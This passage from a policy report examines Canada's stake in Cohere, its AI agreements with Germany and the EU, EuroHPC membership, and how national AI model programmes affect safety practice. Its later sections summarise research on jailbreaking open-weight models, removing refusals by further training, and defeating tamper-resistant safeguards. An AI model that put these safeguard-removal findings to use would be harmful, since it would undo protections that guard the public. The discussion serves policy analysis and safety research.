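Gomez also warns against depending on any single supplier, because that creates a single point of failure. Relying on a national champion can create the same risk. If Canadian departments moved everything to Cohere and the company then failed, raised its prices or lost its engineers, they would have no domestic alternative. The government would also be reluctant to buy from a competitor, because that would reduce the value of its own shares.

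Lucy Hargreaves of Build Canada, a group that campaigns for economic growth, objects that Ottawa will regulate companies that it also owns, funds and buys from (Soltys, 2026, *Why Canada invested in Cohere*). The federal government has already committed to buy shares in Cohere, subsidised its computing and licensed its model for the federal chatbot. The conflict of interest is most serious in regulation, where a strict decision could cost the government money.

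Departments can limit lock-in by keeping several models available, as CANChat does, and by requiring weights they can run themselves. Cohere's Command A+ has an open licence, so a department can already hire another company to run it.

A second objection is that ministers are bad at judging which companies will succeed. Mélanie Joly, the industry minister, announced a year before the investment that "we will build Cohere", so the government had apparently chosen the company well before it settled the terms. Jim Balsillie, former co-head of the company that made the BlackBerry phone, supports strategic public investment in principle but argues that this deal undermines the case for it, according to BetaKit's *Finance Minister calls Cohere the “poster child” for government investment* (2026). Such critics can cite Germany's recent experience with Aleph Alpha.

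Adam Chambers, a Conservative member of parliament, raised a simpler objection. He told McIntyre that if the terms were good, private investors should have provided enough money, since Canada has very large pension funds. "So what's the gap the government was trying to fill in this case?" he asked. Other investors were expected to provide at least C$5.4 billion of the C$7 billion target. If they would also have provided the rest, Canada's C$1.6 billion bought a financial stake and promises but added nothing to Cohere's budget.

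Germany's one-euro share makes this objection harder to dismiss. The German government obtained special rights and promises on jobs and research for almost nothing, although it could also offer public contracts and may have influence over regulatory approval. Canada could have tried to use its own buying power to get similar terms with a smaller investment. Outsiders can't tell which government made the better deal until both publish their terms.

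### The government's reply

François-Philippe Champagne, the finance minister, answers that scale matters in strategic industries and that other countries have supported their own AI champions. If foreign competitors receive public money, a Canadian company that relies only on private investors may grow too slowly. He is right that other countries have done this, but the same reasoning can justify almost any subsidy.

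Evan Solomon, the AI minister, puts more weight on keeping companies in Canada, and presents equity stakes as part of a broader effort to stop promising firms from moving abroad or selling to foreign buyers. Soltys mentions Taalas and Tenstorrent, two AI chip companies with Canadian roots, as examples of what the government wants to prevent. This answers Chambers better, because private investors mostly want the highest price when they sell and may not care whether the buyer is American. The government can accept a lower return in exchange for a Canadian headquarters, though a promise about headquarters is much weaker if the government has no say over who owns the company.

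Ottawa also plans to invest in companies other than Cohere. Its June strategy included the C$500 million Canadian Tech Growth Fund, which will take equity stakes in small and medium-sized companies. The government is also preparing a C$25 billion sovereign wealth fund to invest in Canadian projects and companies alongside private investors. Solomon and Champagne have both said there will be more deals like Cohere's.

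The growth fund partly addresses the complaint about picking winners, because some of its companies can fail without ruining the policy. But the government may invest more than three times as much in Cohere as in the whole fund. That concentration will look wise if Cohere uses the new money to come within a few months of the frontier. Otherwise, Canada will own a small share of a company that sells useful office software, and it could have bought that software for far less.

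## Agreements between governments in Europe and Canada

Germany and Canada can both invest in Cohere, but opening public supercomputers to foreign users and deciding which data may cross a border require agreements between governments. Between December 2025 and October 2026, Canada made several agreements on AI with Germany, Norway and the EU. Most do not commit anyone to a specific sum or deadline. The main exception is Canada's entry into EuroHPC, the body that buys Europe's shared supercomputers.

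The table lists the main agreements, roughly from the least to the most binding.

| Agreement | Date | Money | Who carries it out | Deadline | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada–Norway statement | March 2026 | None named | The two ministers | None | Unclear |
| Canada–Germany Digital Alliance | December 2025 | None named | Contacts in both ministries | AI declaration "in the coming months" | Declaration signed |
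| Joint Declaration of Intent on AI and Sovereign Technology Alliance | February 2026 | None named | The two ministries | None | Plans to invest in LawZero and support Cohere |
| Canada–EU joint statement | October 2026 | Unclear | Leaders, at yearly summits | 2027 summit, for defining Canada's association | Mostly proposals |
| Canada–EU Digital Trade Agreement | October 2026 | Not applicable | Trade officials | None | Negotiated, awaiting signature |
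| Canada's entry into EuroHPC | October 2026 | A contribution, amount unclear | EuroHPC's Governing Board | EuroHPC runs until 2033 | In effect |

### Declarations with Germany and Norway

Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, and Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, announced the Canada–Germany Digital Alliance on 8 December 2025, during a G7 meeting in Montréal. They agreed that contacts in their ministries would write a workplan and that a joint declaration on AI would be among the first results. The Government of Canada's *Joint statement by Canada’s Minister Solomon and Germany’s Minister Wildberger* (2025) lists eight possible subjects for the declaration, including compute, frontier AI and the movement of skilled workers between the two countries.

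The ministers signed the declaration ten weeks later, on 14 February 2026, at the Munich Security Conference. They also launched the Sovereign Technology Alliance, which they hope other trusted countries will join. *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (Government of Canada, 2026) lists the priorities as secure computing infrastructure, research and its commercial use, and skills. The ministers also named a possible partner, LawZero, a Canadian non-profit that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio founded to develop AI that is safe by design. The declaration of intent is a political promise that neither country could enforce in court.

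Norway has promised even less. Solomon met Karianne Tung, Norway's digital minister, at an AI summit in India on 19 February. In the Government of Canada's *Canada-Norway Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation*, published in March, they committed to "exploring" Norway's participation in the new alliance, along with cooperation on compute and on frontier models designed for safety. Norway could be a valuable partner because it has plenty of hydroelectric power for data centres. But the ministers did not agree on any capacity, and it is unclear whether Norway has joined.

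Germany was the featured country in September at ALL IN, a Canadian AI conference where Solomon showcased the alliance (Hogg, *Canada and Germany show what a middle-power AI bet looks like*, 2026). The alliance faced a more important test in early November at Germany's Digital Summit in Berlin, where Solomon and Wildberger discussed their governments' two recent announcements, to invest in LawZero and to support Cohere's growth after its merger with Aleph Alpha (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Minister Solomon concludes visit to Germany to advance Canada’s international AI partnerships*, 2026).

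That is a respectable result for nine months, since many such declarations lead only to more meetings. But it is hard to credit the declaration with all of it, because Canada's national strategy had already called for equity stakes in leading technology companies, and Cohere and Aleph Alpha had commercial reasons to merge. Neither announcement provides a shared data centre, although secure compute was the declaration's first priority.

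The two countries may soon have a stronger agreement. In July 2026 they agreed on a strategic partnership covering defence, investment, industry and AI, which they plan to formalise by the end of the year, according to *Stronger together* (Novak, 2026). Canada also plans to buy up to twelve submarines from the German company TKMS. Unlike a submarine order, the AI cooperation does not yet have a price or a delivery schedule.

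### The Montréal summit

Canada's talks with the EU began with documents much like the German ones. On 8 December 2025, the day of the German announcement, Solomon and Henna Virkkunen of the European Commission signed two memoranda, one on AI and one on digital credentials, such as electronic proof of identity. *EU–Canada Digital Partnership Council*, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), also mentions plans to cooperate on AI Factories and supercomputers, and these plans led to a concrete result within a year.

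At their summit in Montréal on 30 October 2026, Canadian and EU leaders launched an "Alliance for the Future". Canada and the European Union's *Joint Statement* (2026) promises joint work on the technologies behind AI, including "trusted and sovereign cloud and compute infrastructure". The phrase does not make clear whose sovereignty they mean. Under the EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, a cloud company controlled from Canada would normally count as foreign at the two highest levels.

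Most of the summit's other technology plans are also at an early stage. In *Europe and Canada Plot a Digital Alliance as US Ties Fray*, Scott (2026) counts only three that had gone beyond proposals: the digital trade agreement, a pact between competition authorities and Canada's place in EuroHPC. The rest include work towards recognising each other's AI safety assessments.

Another proposal is a new data cable between Canada and Europe. *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities* (McLauchlan, 2026) cites a Canadian think tank's figure that about 80 percent of Canada's internet traffic passes through the United States. Encryption can keep the contents of that traffic private, but it cannot prevent someone from blocking the route. A direct cable would therefore give Canadian users more dependable access to European computers.

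The leaders also want Canada to become the EU's first "associate member", a status that does not yet exist. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen surprised officials on both sides when she proposed it in September. EU officials told reporters that Canada and the EU would shape policy together in areas such as AI, but they were still working out how (Smith, 2026, *Digital trade and critical minerals emerge as key pieces*). The leaders intend to define the relationship by their 2027 summit (The Brussels Times, 2026, *Canada–EU pact targets resilience in supply chains, digital trade and LNG*). It would help Canadian AI companies most to learn whether European public buyers may treat them as domestic suppliers.

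### The digital trade agreement

Canada and the EU negotiated their Digital Trade Agreement between March and October 2026. It will prevent unjustified restrictions on data moving between them and make electronic contracts, signatures and invoices easier to use. The text still needs legal review and translation into every EU language before it goes to the Council and the European Parliament (European Commission's *EU and Canada conclude negotiations on a digital trade agreement* (2026)).

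The digital trade agreement between Canada and the European Union almost conflicts with the form of sovereign AI in which a government keeps all data within its borders, because trade negotiators try to keep data flows open. Canada and the EU avoided a direct conflict by leaving themselves room to regulate. Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-European Union Digital Trade Agreement* lists privacy, public-sector data, government procurement, cybersecurity and national security among the areas where Canada keeps this freedom. A ministry in Ottawa could therefore still insist on a Canadian data centre.

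The agreement mainly benefits private business. If Cohere serves a German manufacturer from Toronto, the agreement should protect Cohere from arbitrary demands to store the manufacturer's data in Germany. It will give much less protection to a company that wants to run AI for the German police.

### How a joint undertaking works

The Commission runs most EU programmes itself, but EuroHPC is a joint undertaking, a separate legal body that can own property, sign contracts and go to court. The Council of the European Union set out EuroHPC's rules in *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2021), which it has since amended to add AI Factories and gigafactories. EuroHPC's members are the EU, the participating states and private associations of companies and researchers.

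Under the 2021 rules, the EU contributes up to €3.1 billion, and the participating states together must at least match it. Each state decides how much to contribute. If the states fall short, the Commission can reduce or suspend the EU's contribution. The private members must contribute at least €900 million but do not sit on the Governing Board, where representatives of the EU and the participating states make the funding decisions. Industry and scientists advise through a second board.

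EuroHPC buys and owns the largest supercomputers. A host, usually a national computing centre, operates each one under a contract governed by EU law, and the EU's Court of Justice settles disputes. EuroHPC may later transfer ownership to the host. Until then, the EU and the host's side divide the computing time according to what each paid, and EuroHPC's Governing Board sets the rules for using the EU's share.

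The EU can also ask EuroHPC for direct access in an emergency, or for work it considers essential to its security and defence. This is sensible for a public asset, but it could delay a foreign participant's projects in a crisis. Canada has joined EuroHPC, whose legal mission includes contributing to the EU's strategic autonomy.

### Canada's seat and its limits

Canada joined EuroHPC as its 39th participating state on the day of the Montréal summit, according to EuroHPC JU's *Canada Becomes the 39th Participating State of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking* (2026). The legal groundwork dates from 2024, when Canada became an associate of Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, an arrangement that lets it take part without belonging to the EU. Countries associated with certain EU programmes can join EuroHPC if they contribute to it. Under the proposed original statutes, reproduced in EU Monitor's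 *Annexes to COM(2018)8* (2018), such a country would become a member simply by notification.

Canada also has to appoint a representative to the Governing Board and agree with EuroHPC on how it will pay Canadian recipients of research grants. It is unclear how much money Canada will contribute.

Its votes depend on the kind of decision and on which EU programme supplies the money. The next table applies the principles of the 2021 regulation to Canada, assuming that Canada is associated with Horizon Europe but not with Digital Europe, the programme that pays for most of the machines.

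| Decision | Who votes | Canada's probable position |
|---|---|---|
| General administration | All participating states, with equal votes | Same vote as Germany |
| Research projects funded by Horizon Europe | EU states by qualified majority, plus associated countries | Has a vote |
| Choosing a host for a new supercomputer | EU states by qualified majority, plus associates of Digital Europe | No vote |
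| Buying and running a particular supercomputer | The EU and the states that help to pay for it | No vote unless it pays |
| Spending Canada's own money on Canadian applicants | Canada can refuse | Veto |

A qualified majority normally means at least 55 percent of member states, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. The population requirement gives France and Germany much more weight than Malta, although neither can decide alone.

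Canada cannot host a EuroHPC supercomputer because the regulation requires the machines to be in EU member states. A Canadian company also cannot lead a gigafactory, because the leader must be under EU control.

Canada can still offer a computer of its own. It is planning a C$890 million programme for a public AI supercomputer, and Solomon told McLauchlan that he was open to connecting it to the European network. EuroHPC's rules allow participating states to connect national machines. Canada would keep ownership and could decide how much time to share, which would give it something to bargain with.

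Canadian researchers and businesses can now apply to use JUPITER, the German supercomputer that leads the network. Some may already have qualified in principle since 2024, because the 2021 regulation opened the EU's share of computing time to users in countries associated with Horizon Europe. This makes the gain in access harder to measure than the announcements suggest. Full membership removes the doubt about eligibility and gives Canada a say in the network's decisions.

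Canada's EuroHPC membership may also need renewing because it depends on Canada's association with Horizon Europe, which ends in 2027. Canada and the EU have only agreed to open negotiations on the programme's successor, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada and the European Union announce new Alliance for the Future* (2026). If those talks failed, Canada could lose that association before EuroHPC ends in 2033.

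### A start-up in Montréal applies for JUPITER

Suppose a start-up in Montréal wants to train a model with 7 billion weights on 2 trillion tokens of text, so that it can draft legal documents in English and French. By the usual rule of thumb, the training takes 8.4 × 10^22 operations, or about 58,000 hours on an H100 chip at 40 percent utilisation. Renting the chip time at $2 an hour would cost about $117,000.

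The start-up first shows that it is established in Canada and describes its project. The project needs too much computing for a trial, so the start-up applies through the large-scale track. EuroHPC checks that the start-up is eligible, and reviewers judge whether the work is worthwhile and whether its software can use JUPITER efficiently. If the EU controls half of JUPITER's computing time, the request is for about 0.05% of the EU's share for one year.

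The Canadian company can apply only for computing time from the EU's half, because Canada did not help pay for the machine. A German competitor would have an advantage because it could also apply to the German authorities for time from their half.

If the application succeeds, staff at the computing centre in Jülich give the company accounts and help it install its software. The company uploads its training text, which then falls under EU data-protection law as well as Canadian privacy law. Training takes two and a half days on 1,000 chips. The company then downloads the weights to a computer in Montréal and deletes its files from JUPITER. After that, it can use the model without permission from anyone in Europe.

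The start-up cannot count on JUPITER to serve its customers. EuroHPC allows only limited commercial use, and its Governing Board sets the fee. A law firm that pays for an assistant expects it to work every day, so the start-up would have to rent chips elsewhere, preferably in Canada. EuroHPC can therefore help Canadian companies create models, but it does little to help Canada run them.

### A CERN for AI

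Some researchers and politicians want governments to go further and develop models together. Their favourite example is CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva that twelve European states founded in 1954. Its members pay roughly according to their national income and have one vote each. Holger Hoos, a computer scientist who co-founded the European research network CLAIRE, has campaigned for a similar centre for AI since 2018.

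In 2024, von der Leyen promised a European AI Research Council that would pool resources as CERN does. In early 2025, the Commission also compared the gigafactories to CERN, although companies are supposed to pay for most of those. RAISE, a virtual institute for AI in science that the Commission launched in November 2025 with €107 million, is a closer match. That sum would fund a useful research programme but would cover only a small part of the cost of one frontier model.

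Alex Petropoulos, Max Reddel and other researchers at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, have proposed a much larger institution, a central laboratory open to trusted countries outside the EU. They estimated that it would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over the first three years. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), by Adrien Abecassis, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, makes a related proposal that middle powers combine their money, chips and researchers to build advanced models.

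CERN is a good model for sharing a cost that no member could justify alone. It also shows that governments can keep paying for a joint project for decades, even when most of the building work and prestige go to one place. A joint AI laboratory could attract researchers who do not want to work for an American company and give universities chips they would not otherwise get.

The analogy with CERN is much weaker when it comes to sharing results. CERN's convention bars military work and requires the laboratory to publish its findings. No member loses anything when another reads a paper on the Higgs boson. A frontier model is worth a great deal to companies and armed forces, so members would argue about who could use it and for what. Publishing the weights would avoid the argument, but it would also give the model to countries that had paid nothing, including the members' rivals.

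CERN can also work slowly because its main machine stays competitive for many years. Its council approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, the first beam circulated in 2008, and the collider was still the most powerful in the world many years later. AI chips fall behind within a few years, so a laboratory that took fourteen years to agree on and build its main machine could not compete at the frontier. The CERN model suits open scientific research and safety research better than it suits competing with OpenAI.

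### An Airbus for AI

People who want a joint project to produce something it can sell usually cite Airbus, the aircraft maker, as an example. Peter Altmaier called for an Airbus for AI in the late 2010s, when he was Germany's economy minister. Joshua Tan and others in the Public AI network have since proposed a jointly owned company for middle powers, also modelled on Airbus, that would develop AI models as a public alternative to the American ones.

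French and German companies formed Airbus in 1970, and Spanish and British ones joined later. None of these countries had an aircraft industry large enough to compete with Boeing. Governments lent money for new aircraft and recovered it from sales. Each country got part of the work, with wings from Britain, fuselage sections from Germany and final assembly in France. By 2003 Airbus was delivering more airliners than Boeing.

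The starting position in AI is similar to the one Airbus faced. A few American companies are far ahead, the fixed costs are huge, and no middle power has a large enough home market. Airbus succeeded without replacing every American supplier, and its first aircraft flew with General Electric engines. Defenders of European models that run on Nvidia chips can reasonably cite this precedent.

Different countries can build an airliner's wings and fuselage sections, but a training run needs thousands of chips working together and one team in charge. Partners could still divide the wider project, with Canada training the general model, for example, Germany adapting it for industry and France providing the data centres. Each country would then want the part with the best jobs, and a division of work chosen to satisfy ministers could slow down the engineers. The United States might also object to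 the subsidies, as it did with Airbus in a trade dispute that lasted from 2004 to 2021.

The time Airbus took to succeed is a more serious problem. An aircraft design can sell for decades, so a company that enters the market late can still earn back its costs. A language model may be surpassed within a year, possibly by one with free weights. A joint AI company would also have to compete with Chinese companies that give their models away, and Airbus had no comparable competitor. The joint company would need customers who valued control enough to pay for it, and most of them would be the governments that owned it.

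### Depending on one another

Joint projects require partners to depend on each other to some extent. If Canada closed its own large computing projects and relied on JUPITER, German and EU officials would have power over Canadian research. If Germany stopped developing general models because Cohere made them, it would depend on decisions in Toronto. A country that wants AI without needing anyone's consent may see this as little better than depending on the United States.

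Friendly governments do put their own interests first. Britain pulled out of the Airbus project in 1969, before the first aircraft had flown, and the British company that designed the wings continued as a contractor. In January 2021, when vaccines were scarce, the EU began to require permission to export them and did not exempt Canada, although it continued to approve shipments there. Later that year, Switzerland broke off talks with the EU on a broad treaty. The EU then refused to associate Switzerland with Horizon Europe, and the Swiss did not regain that status until 2025. Canada's place in EuroHPC relies on the same programme, so it could also be put at risk by a dispute that has little to do with research.

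Wildberger proposes "sovereignty through partnership", in which allies pool their strengths and reduce their dependence on others. The theory behind this goes back to *Power and Interdependence* (1977), in which Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye argued that a country gains power over another when the other needs the relationship more. If a break would hurt both about equally, neither can easily use the threat of one against the other. Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman added in 2019 that states which control the central points of a network, such as the main cloud companies or payment systems, can exploit everyone who has to use them.

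Under this theory, Canada is safer sharing with several partners of moderate size than relying on one very large supplier. This protects Canada only if the dependence is mutual. Trade in digital services is fairly balanced. In 2025 the EU sold Canada €11.2 billion of digitally delivered services and bought €8.6 billion, so both would lose if that trade stopped. Dependence within EuroHPC is much less even. If the EU suspended Canada now, it would lose Canada's contribution and some good researchers, while Canadian users would lose access to every machine in the network. If European scientists ran jobs on Canada's new supercomputer, Canada could respond to a suspension by cutting off their access.

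Mutual dependence also does not protect two partners from a third country on which both depend. Canada and Germany both buy Nvidia's chips, and neither could supply the other if the United States restricted exports to both.

AI has one advantage over aircraft as a joint project. Each partner can keep a copy of the most valuable part, whereas Britain could not have copied the aircraft assembly line in Toulouse. Partners could agree from the start that each member would hold the weights, training code and data, and keep a team that knew how to use them. A country that later fell out with the others would have to find its own chips and pay for its own next model, but it would keep the current one.

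## What national model programmes do to safety practice

A government that pays for a model takes on some responsibility for what people do with it. Critics of national programmes say that smaller developers test less, that every extra competitor gives the others a reason to take less care over safety, and that governments seeking sovereignty favour published weights, which nobody can withdraw. Supporters reply that a state with its own models and experts can oversee AI better than one that only buys it.

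### Safety frameworks and their scores

A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules for testing its models for severe risks and for responding when a model reaches a risk limit. The risks are usually help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of human control over AI. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish a framework, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve that had done so by December 2025, including Cohere. Mistral also made this promise, but METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists it among six companies that had not published a framework. Aleph Alpha is on neither list.

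Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve documents on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, followed by OpenAI at 33 percent, and Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent. The leaders' scores are also poor compared with the 51 percent a company would have reached by copying the best existing practice on every criterion.

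Size does not explain the ranking. G42, a much smaller company from Abu Dhabi, came third with 24 percent, ahead of Microsoft and Amazon with 18 percent each and Nvidia with 16. SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, had helped G42 write its framework, so the result mainly suggests that a smaller developer can produce a decent document with expert help. The scores cover only what companies have promised in writing, and a company may do more or less than it promises.

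The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers companies' safety practices as well as their documents. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. They did not grade Cohere or Aleph Alpha.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Cohere | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published framework for severe risks | Yes | Yes | Yes, but it sets most of them aside | No |
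| Limits | Capability thresholds, mostly without numbers | Capability thresholds, some with numbers | A new model must be no worse than the last | None published |
| Outside testing | Britain's AI Security Institute, among others | US and British institutes, SecureBio, Apollo Research | Security firms, sometimes public bodies | Little or nothing reported |
| Senior safety role | Responsible Scaling Officer | Safety Advisory Group, which the leadership can overrule | Chief Scientist approves releases | None published |
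| Stelling and colleagues | 34% | 33% | 8% | Not scored |
| Future of Life Institute | C+ | C | Not graded | F |

None of these companies gives a figure for its safety staff that would allow a fair comparison.

### Cohere's rule for releasing a model

Cohere's low score results partly from a deliberate choice. In its framework, Cohere (2025) argues that research on severe risks is still too immature to base limits on. For example, it points out that studies of AI and biological weapons often fail to compare a model with an ordinary internet search. The company therefore concentrates on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today", such as unfair summaries of job applications, insecure code, data leaks and abusive content.

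Independent specialists try to break into the developer's software before major releases, and its own testers check whether a model still follows safety instructions when someone rewords them. Most of this testing would be useful to a bank.

Cohere's rule for releasing a model is weaker. It considers a model safe to launch if tests show "no significant regressions" from earlier versions. This rule catches a model whose safeguards have weakened, but not one that has become more dangerous because it is more capable. If the old and new models both refuse 95 percent of requests for malware, the new one passes, even if the malware it writes for the other 5 percent works and the old model's didn't.

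The framework also assumes that Cohere's customers are businesses. It rates the likelihood of malicious use as low because employers control how their staff use the software, and it states that a consumer chatbot would have a different risk profile. But anyone may download Command A+, and someone who runs it at home has no employer supervising them, so the framework's reasoning does not cover this model.

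### Mistral and Aleph Alpha

The Future of Life Institute gave Mistral the lowest score of the nine companies, 0.33 on a scale where an A is worth 4. The evidence sheets list "Not Mentioned" for Mistral Large 3 under every kind of dangerous capability. By comparison, Anthropic had nine biologists and two chemists test Claude Opus 4.7 for dangerous help, and OpenAI gave outside testers versions of GPT-5.5 that refused less often.

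Mistral's grade may not be entirely reliable. The institute campaigns for stricter AI regulation, and its experts graded Mistral before it released Large 4. They relied on public evidence and a survey that Mistral did not answer, so they could not tell whether a company did no testing or tested without publishing the results. But a government that buys from Mistral cannot tell either, unless it can demand the test results privately.

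Aleph Alpha's recent models are small. A model with 7 billion weights would have to train on about 240 trillion tokens to reach the amount of computation at which EU law presumes a severe risk. Demanding a full bioweapons evaluation for such a model would make little sense. Aleph Alpha's merger with Cohere matters more for safety, because Cohere's rules will presumably apply to whatever Aleph Alpha's researchers build next.

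Cost is one reason for smaller developers to do less safety work. Suppose thorough testing costs $10 million for each model. That is less than 2 percent of the cost of the $620 million training run discussed earlier, but almost half of the estimated $22 million computing cost of Large 4. Cost doesn't explain every case, since Elon Musk's xAI has trained some of the largest models in the world, yet the Future of Life Institute gave it an F and found no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

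### Whether weaker models need less testing

Smaller developers can reply that their models are not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. This is convincing for Command A+. Its release probably added very little to the danger, because anyone who wants to misuse an open model can download a better one from China.

The reply is less convincing for Large 4 because the model scored highly on cybersecurity tests. It does security work that American models refuse, which helps defenders, but it cannot reliably distinguish defenders from attackers.

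A lag also protects for less time than it seems to, because the whole field is advancing. The Future of Life Institute recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown software flaws, with some runs costing less than $50. A developer one year behind would have a similar model in the spring of 2027. Software makers can use that year to repair the flaws, but the developer needs a testing team before it has such a model, and it takes time to hire specialists and work out which tests to trust.

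Ordinary harms, such as encouraging a suicidal user or writing abusive messages, do not depend much on a model's capability. Mistral also got an F for current harms, partly because of poor results on standard safety benchmarks. In November 2025, researchers at Cisco tried to bypass the safeguards of eight open-weight models over several rounds of conversation. They succeeded in 93 percent of attempts with Mistral Large 2, the highest rate of the eight, and 26 percent with a small Google model. Mistral could have done better on such tests without matching OpenAI's budget, since the Google model resisted more attacks despite being much smaller than Mistral's.

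### The race model

The second complaint is about how extra developers affect everyone else. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, then all at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, set out the standard version in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*; otherwise it causes a disaster, which gives everyone a payoff of 0.

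A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

In one example, two teams know each other's capabilities, which are 0.9 for A and 0.7 for B, and *e* is 0.5. B can win only if its safety level is more than 0.2 below A's. If A chooses 0.5, B can win with just under 0.3. Winning is then worth almost 0.3 to B, while letting A win is worth only 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so B cuts its safety. If A chooses 0.4, B would have to go down to 0.2 to win, which is worth 0.2 to B, the same as A's victory. B then has nothing to gain by cutting its safety, so A can stay at 0.4.

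In general, the leader can afford a safety level of

*s* = lead ÷ *e*, up to a maximum of 1

where the lead is the difference in capability between the first team and the second. The risk of disaster is 1 − *s*. The next table adds a third team to the example.

| Teams | Lead | Winner's safety level | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.9) and B (0.7) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A, B and a distant third team (0.3) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
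| A, B and a close third team (0.85) | 0.05 | 0.1 | 90% |

The distant team has no effect, because it could not win even if it abandoned safety. The close team narrows the lead, so the leader gives up most of its remaining safety to stay ahead.

When capabilities are random, adding teams usually shrinks the leader's lead. With capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1 and *e* still at 0.5, the average risk is 42 percent for two teams and 67 percent for five. If capabilities instead range from 0 to 4, so that skill matters more than cutting corners, the averages fall to 12 and 27 percent. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman were surprised to find that teams take more risks when they know more about one another's capabilities.

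### Developers behind the leaders

In this model, the finding that extra teams raise the risk depends on four assumptions: there is a single prize, safety work slows development, each team wants to be the one that wins, and the new team is close enough to the front to threaten the leader. Mistral and Cohere are currently too far behind to meet the last condition. Many of their customers are also not looking for the first transformative AI. For example, a ministry that wants a model it can keep will not switch to whichever company finishes first.

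The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause if their models became too dangerous. Some made a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have put a lasting alternative in place. These four companies compete mainly with one another and with Chinese developers, and there is no sign that any of them loosened its rules because of competition from developers in Toronto or Paris.

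A national programme could still have this effect if it succeeded. OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A frontier Mistral model published without a safety framework would be such a system. Stelling and colleagues warn that several companies measure their risks relative to competitors', which could lower standards for all of them. The critics' argument is therefore weak against the current programmes but fairly strong against the ambition to catch up, which Canada uses to justify much of its investment in Cohere.

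However, another close competitor makes little difference to the risk if the two leading companies are almost level. In the model, a lead of 0.01 gives a 98 percent risk before anyone else joins.

More developers would also make it harder to agree on a pause. Anthropic and OpenAI have said they support having the option to slow down, but only if other well-resourced companies in several countries stop at the same time under terms that everyone can verify. If each company has an independent 90 percent chance of agreeing, five will all agree 59 percent of the time and seven only 48 percent. Real decisions are not independent, however, and a government with a stake in a developer could push it to sign or to refuse.

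### Weights that nobody can recall

The third complaint concerns open weights, which appeal to governments because no supplier can switch them off. For the same reason, a developer cannot correct a mistake in copies that people have already downloaded. After the June jailbreak, Anthropic could repair Fable 5's safeguards for every user. If it had published the weights, anyone with a copy could have kept using the model without the fix. A developer also cannot see what people do with a downloaded model or close the account of someone who abuses it.

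Most safeguards are easy to remove from published weights. Models learn to refuse harmful requests late in training, and a user can undo this at low cost by training the model further on a modest number of examples. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), chaired by Yoshua Bengio, lists the main differences from closed models: users can remove the safeguards more easily, use the model without being monitored and keep it permanently.

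Researchers have tried to build safeguards that withstand attempts to remove them. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues tested two leading methods in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) and found that small changes in the attack were often enough to defeat them. A more promising approach removes dangerous material before training, so there is no hidden knowledge to restore. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered texts on biological threats out of the training data of a model with 6.9 billion weights. The model resisted up to 300 million tokens of further training meant to restore the knowledge, and filtering did not noticeably reduce its general abilities. But the model could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, and it is unclear how well filtering works for much larger models or for cyberattacks, which use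 the same skills as ordinary programming.

Before releasing a model's weights, a developer can also test how harmful others could make it. OpenAI did this for its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. It trained a version of the larger model to be as harmful as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and released the original models after finding that even this version stayed below its threshold for high risk. The test needs specialists and some computing time, but far less than training a model. Cohere and Mistral could run it too, and a government could make it a condition of their funding.

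Safety products work only if the person running the model chooses to use them. In August 2026 Mistral released Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that checks text and images against a policy the operator writes in plain language and returns yes or no, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mistral introduces Shieldstral to provide lightweight policy-aware moderation for AI models* (2026). A ministry can run Shieldstral alongside Large 4 to block abuse by its own users, but a criminal who has downloaded Large 4 can run it without Shieldstral.

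Sovereignty requires a ministry to have its own copy of a model's weights, but it does not require the weights to be published. Cohere's federal licence for Command A worked this way, with one copy on approved machines. Private copies still reduce monitoring, because Cohere cannot see what happens on a customer's own systems and expects the customer to monitor use. A government department can do that reasonably well, and it is easy to identify and contact if something goes wrong. Publication has separate benefits, such as letting outside researchers examine the model, but for a dangerous model, a licence of this kind would give a government nearly all the control it wants at a much lower risk.

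### What the AI Act requires

Supporters of domestic capacity argue that it lets a state test and regulate AI. The EU has the most developed rules. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required the makers of general-purpose models to document them, give information to companies that build on them, follow copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Makers of free open-source models are exempt from the first two duties.

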